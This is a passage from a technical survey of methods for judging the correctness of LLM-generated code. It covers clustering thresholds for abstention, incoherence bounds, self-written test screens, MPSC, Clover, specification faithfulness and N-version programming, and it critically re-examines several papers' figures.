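A selection rule returns the best-ranked candidate even when every candidate is wrong. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, generated 100 programs for each of 212 LiveCodeBench tasks, and on 31% of the tasks none was correct. No selection rule could succeed on those tasks, but a system could abstain by returning no program.

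To abstain, a system needs an absolute standard for how much agreement is enough. Suppose the largest behavioural cluster, the biggest group of candidates that behave alike, holds 90 of 100 candidates on one task and 12 of 100 on another. A selection rule returns a program for both tasks, while a system that can abstain might answer only the first. A stricter standard reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections and lowers coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer.

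### Functional clustering with a threshold

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's method adds a threshold *τ*, between 0 and 1, to the exact clustering described earlier. A model writes *n* candidate programs and *m* inputs, and the system groups the programs whose outputs match on all *m* inputs. The system returns any program from the largest group if that group contains at least *τ* × *n* programs, and otherwise abstains.

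With 100 programs and *τ* = 0.6, the system answers only if at least 60 programs behave identically.

For LiveCodeBench, the researchers took 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, both 2024 models, and had GPT-4o write the inputs. They left out seven tasks that accept more than one output. They then looked for thresholds that kept wrong answers at or below 2%, 1% and 0%.

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
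|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0% |
| Largest group, no threshold | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Threshold for at most 2% wrong | 36.8% | 1–2% | about 62% |
| Threshold for at most 1% wrong | 25.5% | under 1% | about 74% |
| Threshold for no wrong answers | 15.6% | 0% | 84.4% |

Without a threshold, choosing the largest group gives 108 correct answers and 104 wrong ones. The 2% threshold loses 30 of the correct answers but avoids about 100 of the wrong ones, a trade many users would accept. Only three or four wrong answers then remain, and eliminating them means losing another 45 correct ones.

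The paper describes the 2% as the error rate of returned answers, but its numbers fit only if 2% is a share of all tasks. At the 1% setting, the system returned about 54 correct programs. It must also have returned at least one wrong program, because otherwise the zero-error threshold would have allowed the same 54. One wrong answer in 55 is an error rate of 1.8%, which is above 1%. At the 2% setting, three or four of about 82 returned answers were therefore wrong, an error rate of 4% to 5%.

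The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure errors. Even if they had fixed the strictest threshold in advance, 33 error-free answers would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence.

### What a large group guarantees

More samples make the size of a group a better estimate of how often the model writes programs with that behaviour. Let *C* be the probability that a sampled program has a particular behaviour. If *C* is below *τ*, the probability that this behaviour still reaches the threshold among *n* programs is at most

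exp(−*n* × *D*), where *D* = *τ* ln(*τ*/*C*) + (1 − *τ*) ln((1 − *τ*)/(1 − *C*)).

For *C* = 0.4, *τ* = 0.6 and *n* = 100, *D* is about 0.081 and the bound is about 0.0003. Ravuri and Amarasinghe call this event a false acceptance, but it depends on how common a behaviour is, and a common behaviour can be wrong. If 70% of the model's median programs return the lower middle value, that misreading passes the 0.6 threshold about 99% of the time with 100 programs, and the rate gets closer to 100% with more programs.

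The errors that survived the threshold fit this account. The researchers inspected every task whose largest group was wrong, sorted the failures by cause, and recalculated the zero-error threshold with some causes removed. The number of correct answers stayed at 33 when they removed the 22 tasks with one-line mistakes or incomplete programs. It rose to 54 when they instead removed the 14 tasks where the programs had overlooked a stated constraint, and to 78 when they also removed 17 tasks with an unsuitable algorithm. These misunderstandings produced groups large enough to raise the threshold for every other task, which one-line mistakes and incomplete programs rarely did.

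On four HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o misread the description and returned wrong programs above the 2% threshold. One task asks for numbers sorted by the sum of their digits. Its reference counts the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −12 has a digit sum of 1, but the description shows this rule only through an example. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, GPT-4o solved all four tasks with high confidence.

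Mixing two models probably helped on LiveCodeBench. The researchers saw no errors when the largest group held more than 57% of the candidates. Each model supplied half of the candidates, so a group that large had to include programs from both and could not come from a misreading peculiar to one model. The mixture also lowers coverage, because only 22% of Claude 3 Haiku's programs were correct. If only GPT-4o can solve a task, the correct group can hold at most half of the candidates, which is below the 57% threshold.

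### Setting the threshold in advance

A threshold for practical use has to come from other tasks. CodeRefuser, a system presented by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, sets its threshold on calibration tasks with trusted tests. For each of these tasks, the model writes *n* programs, of which *c* pass. The chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* are all wrong is

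H@*k* = (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* wrong programs) / (ways to choose *k* from all *n*).

With *k* = 1, this is the share of wrong programs. Calibration tries many thresholds and keeps those for which a statistical test supports an average risk below a chosen limit *α*. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. It doesn't require errors to be independent, because the calibration tasks include the model's shared errors too.

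However, the risk in this guarantee is also an average over all tasks, with each abstention counted as zero. Suppose *k* = 1, *α* is 10%, and the system answers 20% of tasks. Half of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) describes a method that instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted results that are wrong. This is closer to what a user wants to know. By default, the method scores a program by the average log-probability of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) rather than by agreement among candidates. It uses generated unit tests to check correctness.

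When a task doesn't define the output for an input, such as the empty list earlier, correct programs can disagree on it and fall into separate clusters. The system may then abstain on a task that the model has solved. CodeRefuser therefore removes inputs on which many candidates fail or give widely differing outputs. This prevents some false rejections, but a valid, difficult input can also produce many different outputs, so the filter may remove evidence that the candidates are unreliable.

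### Incoherence as a lower bound on error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure disagreement without forming groups. For a given task, they define two probabilities:

- The error *E* is the probability that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input.
- The incoherence *I* is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input.

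Measuring *E* requires the right answers, while *I* requires only running the programs. The link between them assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. If two programs then give different outputs, at least one is wrong, so the probability that they differ can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Each of those probabilities is *E*, which gives

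*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2.

The derivation allows the two programs' errors to be correlated, so the bound still holds when both programs reflect the same misreading, though the misreading can make it uninformative.

Suppose 20% of a model's median programs contain the misreading and take the lower middle value, while the rest are correct. Half of the test inputs are lists of even length with two different middle values, and the programs differ only on those. The error is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Two sampled programs are of different kinds with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the incoherence is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, which gives a lower bound of 0.08 on the error.

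| Programs with the misreading | Incoherence | Lower bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The lower bound is close to the actual error when most programs are correct. When most programs share the misreading, incoherence falls as the error rises, and it reaches zero when every program makes the same mistake. Incoherence gives no upper bound on the error, so low incoherence doesn't show that a program is correct.

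Valentin and colleagues also calculate how many samples the estimate needs, where one sample is a fresh pair of programs and a fresh input. To be within *ε* of the true incoherence with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to take

ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

samples, rounded up. For *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, that is 738. Merely detecting disagreement takes fewer. If the incoherence is at least *ε*, then ln(*δ*) / ln(1 − *ε*) samples will reveal a difference with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, that is 299.

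Those 299 samples would require 598 programs per task. To save money, the experiments drew ten programs per task and reused them with 1,000 inputs, so the formulas describe those ten programs rather than the model. If 5% of the model's programs contain a particular wrong behaviour, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten has it, in which case no number of inputs will reveal it.

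### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

The study covered 16 models on the 164 HumanEval tasks and 426 tasks from MBPP. The researchers generated inputs by fuzzing, starting from the benchmarks' own test inputs. Of the tasks where they measured any error, 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval also showed some incoherence.

Valentin and colleagues summarise this as detecting about two thirds of incorrect programs without false positives, but the figure counts tasks on which at least one sampled program gave a wrong output, not individual programs. The absence of false positives follows from the inequality. If only one output is acceptable, programs sampled from a model that never errs on a task can't disagree. But disagreement doesn't show that any particular program is wrong. In the median example with 20% misreadings, a system that abstained whenever two programs differed would nearly always reject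 the task, even though a random candidate is correct 80% of the time.

Tasks with zero incoherence still had a substantial average error. It was 18.7% on MBPP, compared with 30.1% over all tasks, and 4.7% on HumanEval, compared with 10.5%. Some of the remaining error may reflect ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference programs, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, reports these differences. The HumanEval results for three of the models are below.

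| Model | Tasks with errors that incoherence detected | Average error, all tasks | Average error at zero incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Agreement was good evidence of correctness for Llama, the smallest of the three models, but it lowered the expected error by only 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus. Claude's programs seldom differed, so most of its errors on this benchmark were consistent across all ten samples. If a model becomes more consistent as it becomes more accurate, agreement among its own programs is less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

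Sampling more widely helps somewhat. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs per task, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost of generating the programs rose from $1.76 to $43.95. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more varied, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 80%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only six points.

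Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with zero incoherence and compared this ranking with one based on correctness. The rank correlations were 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they concluded that incoherence could replace reference solutions in benchmarks. Replacing them would be risky as a general practice, because a model that always returned the same wrong answer would rank first.

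### A test on harder problems

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) found incoherence much less useful on LiveCodeBench. The paper measured how well several scores separate correct first programs from wrong ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, the incoherence tool scored between 0.53 and 0.69.

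Their own scores use a graded distance between behavioural clusters, calculated as the average difference in outcome over all inputs, with partial weights for some errors and crashes. One score, SDE, sums *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of clusters, where *p* is a cluster's share of the programs and *d* is the distance between the two clusters. It reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83. A variant, DSDE, measures only how far the other programs are from the one the user would receive, and reached 0.81 to 0.84.

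He, Sharma and David attribute the improvement to grading disagreements instead of treating them as all or nothing, but the definitions don't fully support that explanation. Incoherence already reflects how many inputs two programs differ on. If every difference counts as 1, incoherence is exactly twice SDE, so both rank tasks in the same order. The gap in their results must come from the handling of errors and crashes or from how the study estimated incoherence. DSDE does measure something different, because its score depends on which program the user receives.

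All of these scores are weaker when correct programs can return different outputs. On BigCodeBench, He, Sharma and David grouped programs by whether they met conditions from the specification instead of by exact output, and DSDE's AUROC was 0.67.

### Screening programs by their own tests

A filter can use less compute by skipping the comparison between candidates and keeping each program that passes the tests written along with it. Data curators use such filters to collect training examples, and a coding tool could use one to decide whether to answer. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (October 2026) audited one such filter on two separate sets of 32 tasks from HumanEval+. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GPT-OSS-120B each wrote four programs per task, with at least three tests for each program, giving 128 attempts per model in each set.

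The screen accepted a program if the code and tests compiled, the code defined the required function, the tests included at least three distinct assertions that called it, and all the tests passed. The researchers compared these decisions with HumanEval+'s own test suite, which was not in either model's prompt.

They applied the screen under two execution contracts, meaning rules for how the program and its tests run together. The inline contract runs both as one piece of code. Because the prompt had not said what to call the program's file, many of Qwen's tests began by importing the function from a file called `solution`, which didn't exist. The alternative contract makes the program available under the name its tests import. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the inline contract and the number after it is for the alternative.

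| Task set and model | Admitted | Admitted but failed the independent suite | Rejected but passed the independent suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen | 80 → 100 | 4 → 4 | 43 → 23 |
| First, GPT-OSS | 100 → 100 | 7 → 7 | 20 → 20 |
| Second, Qwen | 83 → 98 | 4 → 5 | 34 → 20 |
| Second, GPT-OSS | 107 → 107 | 9 → 9 | 14 → 14 |

Under the inline contract, between 5% and 8% of the admitted programs failed the independent suite. This rate is low partly because most of the programs were good before any screening. Over the four groups, the screen removed 23 of the 47 compiling programs that failed the suite, along with 111 of the 457 that passed it. In Qwen's first group, it removed only passing programs, so the share of failures rose from 4 in 123 to 4 in 80. These counts come from only 64 tasks, and the failures were concentrated on a few of them.

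Changing the contract led to the acceptance of 34 more good programs and one more bad one. Many of the remaining rejections came from faulty tests. For the first set, Usami and colleagues replaced each of the 54 programs that had passed the independent suite but failed their own tests under the inline contract with the benchmark's reference solution. The tests still failed in 53 cases. A missing file caused 23 of these failures, but some of the other tests had wrong expected outputs. One test expected 15 as the median of six numbers whose middle values were 6 and 10. Two others each required the same function call to return two different results.

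The effect on users also depends on how the system chooses among the admitted programs. Usami and colleagues simulated a system that returns the first admitted program for each task and abstains if there is none. The results below are totals across both models and both task sets.

| Rule | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program that compiles | 116 | 12 | 0 |
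| First program that passes the screen | 109 | 9 | 10 |

The system abstained on ten tasks, which avoided three wrong answers but lost seven correct ones. The alternative contract admitted 35 more programs, but all of them were for tasks that already had an admitted program, so the system still abstained on the same ten tasks.

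## Adding a specification as a third check

A specification applies to every permitted input, while tests and voting compare programs only on the inputs that a model or a fuzzer produces. Besides property-based testing and proofs, Lahiri describes a third way to check a program against its specification, which is to evaluate its postconditions every time it runs in production. This slows the software down and catches a bug only when it occurs.

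### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

A specification can easily leave something out. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious postcondition is that the output is in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can satisfy this by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A verifier could prove that this program meets the specification for every input.

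What's missing is a link between the output and the input. Requiring the same length rules out the empty list but still allows [0,0,0] as the result of sorting [3,1,2]. Also requiring the same set of values isn't enough, because [1,1,2] would then be an acceptable result for [2,1,2]. The output has to contain each value exactly as often as the input does:

```python
from collections import Counter

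def postcondition(numbers, result):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    return in_order and Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

`Counter` counts how often each value occurs. With both conditions, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, and the specification doesn't need to describe a sorting algorithm. To rule out 2 as the median of [1,2,3,4], however, a postcondition has to say that the result is the average of the two middle values, so its author has to make the same choice as the program's author.

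A specification can also be too strong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that searches an array and returns an index where a given value occurs, or −1 if there is none. The paper's code happens to return the first such index, and a model wrote a postcondition that required the first. The request allows any matching index, so this postcondition would reject a correct program that searches from the end.

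Preconditions can also be too narrow or too broad. If a precondition is too narrow, the program goes unchecked on inputs that the user cares about. Sun and colleagues found an example among 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. One function's description says it works on empty arrays, but its precondition requires a non-empty one. If a precondition is missing, a tool may report failures on inputs that the function was never meant to handle, and *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) warns that such reports can lead developers away from the real bug.

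One of the same 50 programs has an extremely weak specification. Its function should report whether a list contains another list as an unbroken stretch. The postcondition amounts to "if it does, then true", which holds whatever the function returns. The last line of the code sets the result to false, so the function always returns false and still satisfies its specification.

### MPSC: scoring programs, tests and specifications together

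Specifications can help select a program even when many of them are wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents multi-perspective self-consistency (MPSC), in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 200 programs, 100 tests and 50 specifications for each task. Each specification was a precondition and a postcondition written as Python functions, so checking it didn't require a theorem prover.

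MPSC treats all of these as points in a graph with three parts and links only points from different parts. The weight of a link measures how well the two points agree.

| Pair | Weight of the link |
|---|---|
| Program and test | 1 if the program returns the expected output, otherwise 0 |
| Specification and test | 1 if the test satisfies both the precondition and the postcondition, otherwise 0 |
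| Program and specification | Share of inputs on which the program's output satisfies the postcondition, with inputs that violate the precondition counted as satisfied |

Suppose a postcondition requires the average of the two middle values, and half of the inputs are even-length lists with two different middle values. The program that returns the lower middle value then has a link of weight 0.5 to that specification.

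The system next looks for a score *f* for every point. Points with a strong link should have similar scores, and each score should stay close to a starting value *φ*. Two penalties express these aims:

*L*_inter = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs,

*L*_intra = ½ × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *φ*ᵢ)², summed over all points.

*W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link. MPSC chooses the scores that minimise

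*α* × *L*_inter + (1 − *α*) × *L*_intra,

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and it returns the program with the highest score. If a program has a score of 0.8 and a test that it passes has 0.2, their link adds 0.36 to the first penalty. At the minimum, each score is a weighted average of the point's own starting value and its neighbours' scores. (The experiments used a version that also adjusts for how many links each point has.)

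The starting value measures agreement within one part of the graph. In the main version, a program's starting value is proportional to

number of programs with identical links × number of linked tests × number of linked specifications,

which is CodeT's product with a third factor. These starting values matter a great deal. With the same starting value for every point, MPSC scored 74.2% on HumanEval, below CodeT's 78.1%. With the product, it scored 83.4%.

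| Benchmark | Single sample | CodeT | MPSC | MPSC without specifications | MPSC without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.4% | 78.1% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 78.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 58.8% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 68.5% |
| MBPP | 66.8% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| CodeContests | 2.6% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% |

GPT-4 scored 81.5% on HumanEval at the time, so selection raised the weaker model's score above GPT-4's. The gains in the paper's abstract, such as 15.9 points on HumanEval and 9.4 on CodeContests, are from the variant that did best on each benchmark. On those two, the best variant also used the worked examples in the task description.

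Adding specifications improved results by about one point on HumanEval and almost nothing on HumanEval+. A likely reason is that only 46% of the generated specifications for HumanEval were accurate, compared with 64% of the tests and 68% of the programs. On MBPP, where 54% of the specifications but only 35% of the tests were accurate, leaving out the specifications hurt results more than leaving out the tests. Specifications may therefore be most useful when the tests are poor, although two benchmarks are weak evidence for that.

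Huang and colleagues assume that two outputs that agree are either both correct or both incorrect. Weak specifications break this assumption. For example, a specification that the median lies between the smallest and largest values is correct, but all three median candidates satisfy it, so the links bring the scores of right and wrong programs closer together.

### Clover's six checks

Clover checks one program at a time rather than ranking candidates. It takes the program, its formal annotations (the precondition and postcondition in Dafny) and its docstring (a prose description of the code), and accepts them only if all six checks pass. One check is a proof. In each of the others, GPT-4 generates one of the three artefacts from another alone, and the system compares the result with the original.

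| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| (not used) | (nothing) | Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| Annotations | Code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring | Annotations | Dafny proves that the two sets are equivalent |
| Annotations | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two have the same meaning |
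| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 judges whether the two have the same meaning |

Two of the six checks are thus decided by a proof tool, two by running the code, and two by a model. Even the Dafny and test results can depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the original.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 small textbook programs. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct triples (75%) with one attempt at each check. Clover accepted 52 (87%) when each check had ten attempts and needed only one to succeed. Many of the false rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny syntax.

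The researchers also made four incorrect versions of each triple by changing the docstring, weakening the annotations, weakening both the docstring and the annotations, or changing both the code and the annotations. In all 240 cases, the code still satisfied its annotations, so Dafny alone would have accepted every one. Clover rejected them all, both with one attempt and with ten. Writing new annotations from the docstring was the most effective check, rejecting 221 of the 240 with one attempt. GPT-4's comparisons of docstrings were much weaker because it often missed details that one docstring left out or added.

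With no false acceptances among 60 triples of one kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Another experiment used GPT-4's own errors. GPT-4 wrote code and annotations from the docstring alone, 20 times for each of the 60 programs, and produced at least one correct pair for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct pair for 39 of those 41 and never accepted an incorrect one. These results support Clover for short programs with precise docstrings, which Sun and colleagues had written and checked by hand.

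### Clover and a misread docstring

If the six checks were independent, a correct triple would pass all of them with probability 0.59, the product of their separate pass rates. The measured rate was 0.75, because programs that pass one check tend to pass the others. Sun and colleagues therefore don't assume the checks are independent, and their theory covers only one reconstruction at a time.

That theory rests on what they call consistency alignment. When GPT-4 translates an artefact into another form, they assume, its most likely translation is nearly always the right one. Let *c*₀ be the probability that the most likely translation matches an artefact that is in fact inconsistent with the original. The theorem says that a check accepts an inconsistent pair with probability at most

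*c*₀ + (1 − *c*₀) × (1 − *p* + *p* × *u*).

Here *u* is a small upper limit on the chance of producing any particular less likely translation, and *p*, which should be close to 1, is the probability that this limit holds. If *c*₀ is near zero, the bound is too.

Suppose the docstring says "return the median" and GPT-4 reads this as the lower middle value. The code returns that value and the annotations require it, so Dafny's proof succeeds. New code generated from the annotations matches the original code. New annotations and new code generated from the docstring repeat the misreading, so they match too. The only remaining check is GPT-4's comparison of "the median" with a more specific description such as "the lower of the two middle values", and GPT-4 tended to overlook this kind of added detail. For this docstring, *c*₀ is 1, so the bound is also 1 and guarantees nothing.

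The effect of repeated attempts also depends on how often the model misreads the docstring. The table covers only the two checks that start from the docstring and assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of misreading the docstring | Triple | Passes both checks, one attempt | Passes both checks, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Misread | 81% | Over 99% |
| 90% | Correct | 1% | 42% |
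| 10% | Misread | 1% | 42% |
| 10% | Correct | 81% | Over 99% |

Ten attempts rescue many correct triples from rejection, but they also give an uncommon misreading ten chances to recur.

Clover requires a docstring that determines a single output for every input, which would exclude the vaguest requests. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't detect an edge case that the code, annotations and docstring all miss, though they hadn't seen this happen. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal such a case, because each of the 240 incorrect triples kept at least one artefact from the correct original, and they left out the category in which all three change.

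### Writing specifications for existing code

Newer models are far better at writing annotations that a verifier accepts. Faria and colleagues removed all the formal annotations from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, its descriptive comments and a set of tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each tried to write the missing annotations. The system kept the better result and, if the proof failed, sent Dafny's error messages back for another attempt. The system verified 47.3% of the programs after one attempt, 94.5% after five and 98.2% after eight. The original GPT-4 reached 34.5% after ten.

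The 98.2% is the share of programs that Dafny verified along with their tests. To find out whether the specifications were right, the researchers compared the generated preconditions and postconditions for all 110 programs with versions written by experts. In 106 cases (96.4%), the two were logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong.

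The tests probably contributed to the high rate. Dafny tries to prove each expected result from the function's precondition and postcondition alone, without running the test or using the code inside the function. If a sorting function's postcondition requires only that the output be in order, Dafny can't prove that sorting [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3], and the failed proof reveals that the postcondition is too weak. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude and found seven in which the code satisfied its specification but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition.

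A specification that is too strong passes ordinary tests, so the researchers added statements that Dafny should not be able to prove. For example, a search for 3 in [3,2,1,3] may correctly return index 0 or index 3. If Dafny can prove that the answer is 0, the postcondition is too strong. With these negative tests, Claude corrected all four faulty specifications.

All four had been consistent with the code, which suggests that the model took some of its specification from what the program does. That does little harm when the program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when it may not be. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro a programming-contest problem with a human-written C program for it, and asked for a formal specification. They did not warn the models that 903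 of the 1,403 programs were incorrect. A faithful specification should make the proof fail for an incorrect program.

Wang and colleagues found that incorrect programs sometimes passed the verifier, for two reasons. A weak specification, such as one requiring the median to lie between the smallest and largest values, permits both right and wrong behaviour. A misled specification, such as one requiring the result to be the lower middle value, describes what the faulty code does. In both cases the proof is valid, but it is little evidence that the program does what the user asked.

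In another procedure, the model works out the conditions from the problem description before it sees the code, and a second model judges whether each draft fits the description. This didn't fully solve the problem. HoarePrompt, which traces through a program in ordinary language without any formal proof, was better at predicting whether the code met its requirement. However, the comparison counted every unsuccessful proof as a verdict that the program was wrong, so some of the gap may reflect the limits of the prover rather than unfaithful specifications.

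Results from small programs may not carry over to large projects. In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, then measured whether these accepted valid behaviour and rejected invalid behaviour. On tasks from whole software repositories, the best model had a pass rate of only 20.2%. The models also did worse at writing specifications than at writing code.

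A partial specification can still be useful. In *SpecProbe*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to turn a method's documentation into a postcondition. Their system inserts the postcondition into the program, evaluates it while the project's tests run, and classifies the result as a match, a mismatch or a condition that could not run. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, this revealed 80 of 726 bugs (11%). For 95% of those 80, the original test's error trace, which lists the methods that were active when the test failed, did not include the method that SpecProbe checked, so the mismatch gave developers a new place to look. A mismatch could also mean that the documentation is out of date or that the model misread it.

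### Checking that a specification says what the user meant

A proof can't show that a specification matches the user's request, because the verifier isn't given the request. Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of requests paired with formal specifications. Its Dafny part contains 182 mismatched pairs, and in all of them the code satisfies the specification. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites VeriAct, which found that Dafny specifications often have the wrong meaning even when the verifier accepts them.

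The most direct way to check a specification is to compare it with test examples, as described earlier. The specification should accept correct outputs and reject altered ones. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a system that generates such tests for each requirement. The system also tests the precondition with inputs the function isn't meant to handle, such as a list that mixes numbers and words for a sorting function. It then uses the failing tests to revise the specification.

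A specification can also be tested against buggy programs instead of altered outputs. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, credits Endres and colleagues with a measure of how well a specification distinguishes a reference program from faulty variants of it, similar to a mutation score. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), the average correct postcondition from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught three quarters of the distinct faulty variants. So even a postcondition that holds for every correct output may miss a quarter of the bugs.

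**Translating a specification back into English** lets people who can't read formal logic see what it guarantees. Clover already included this step, and Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, refines it. One model translates the specification without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one example, a function should remove the first element of an array, but its specification requires the result to contain everything from index 0 through the second-to-last element. The translation reads "all elements except the last one", which makes the mistake obvious.

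Hiding the request matters because a model that has just read "remove the front element" is biased toward reading the specification that way. When Amster and colleagues showed the request to the translating model, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The next table compares claimcheck with a single model that is given both the request and the specification. In the middle row, that model also receives claimcheck's list of harmless rewordings and common errors. Each score is the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are languages for mathematical proofs, and their part of the benchmark consists of math competition problems.

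| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| One model sees both, with the list | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

The advantage depends on the judge. In a version where the judge also saw the specification, the gain was up to 27 points for the weakest model and zero for the strongest.

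On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones. If 5% of specifications in practice were unfaithful and these rates still applied, about 0.3% of the accepted ones would be unfaithful. But more than 60% of the warnings would be false alarms, so somebody would have to check each one. The rates might also differ in practice, because the benchmark's unfaithful pairs come from deliberate alterations, such as a reversed condition or a changed number. AfterVibe mentions the Verus-SpecGym benchmark, where running specifications on examples exposed errors that a model acting as judge had missed.

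A model can also write the specification twice, and a disagreement between the versions shows that at least one needs attention. If both versions use the same language, they may repeat the same mistake. The method in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* therefore uses two purpose-built languages that can both express the correct specification but differ so much in structure that the model can't carry a formula from one to the other. The system accepts the two versions only if they are equivalent. This should help with errors that arise while the model is writing the logic, but a model that misunderstands the requirement, for example by taking "median" to mean the lower middle value, can express the same misunderstanding in both languages.

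**Asking the user.** The user can correct that belief, preferably without reading a whole specification. An English translation that includes "the lower of the two middle values" may be enough for a user who wanted the average to object. A concrete question is easier still. As with competing programs, the user only has to pick the right output for an input on which two specifications differ. Lahiri argues that even a few specifications at points of likely ambiguity are useful, and that teams can write fuller ones where reliability matters more. For the median, a single condition on lists of even length would rule out the misreading.

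## How often independently written programs fail together

Most of these methods rely on different programs making different mistakes. N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, relies on the same assumption. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All *N* versions then run on every input, and the system uses the majority output.

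If two versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes several early uses of multiple versions. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating an output as correct whenever they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers.

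### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification. The program receives up to 100 radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions (most of them geometric), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For example, one condition is that at least one set of three consecutive points doesn't fit inside a circle of a given radius. The specification had proved ambiguous in an earlier study, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

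Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

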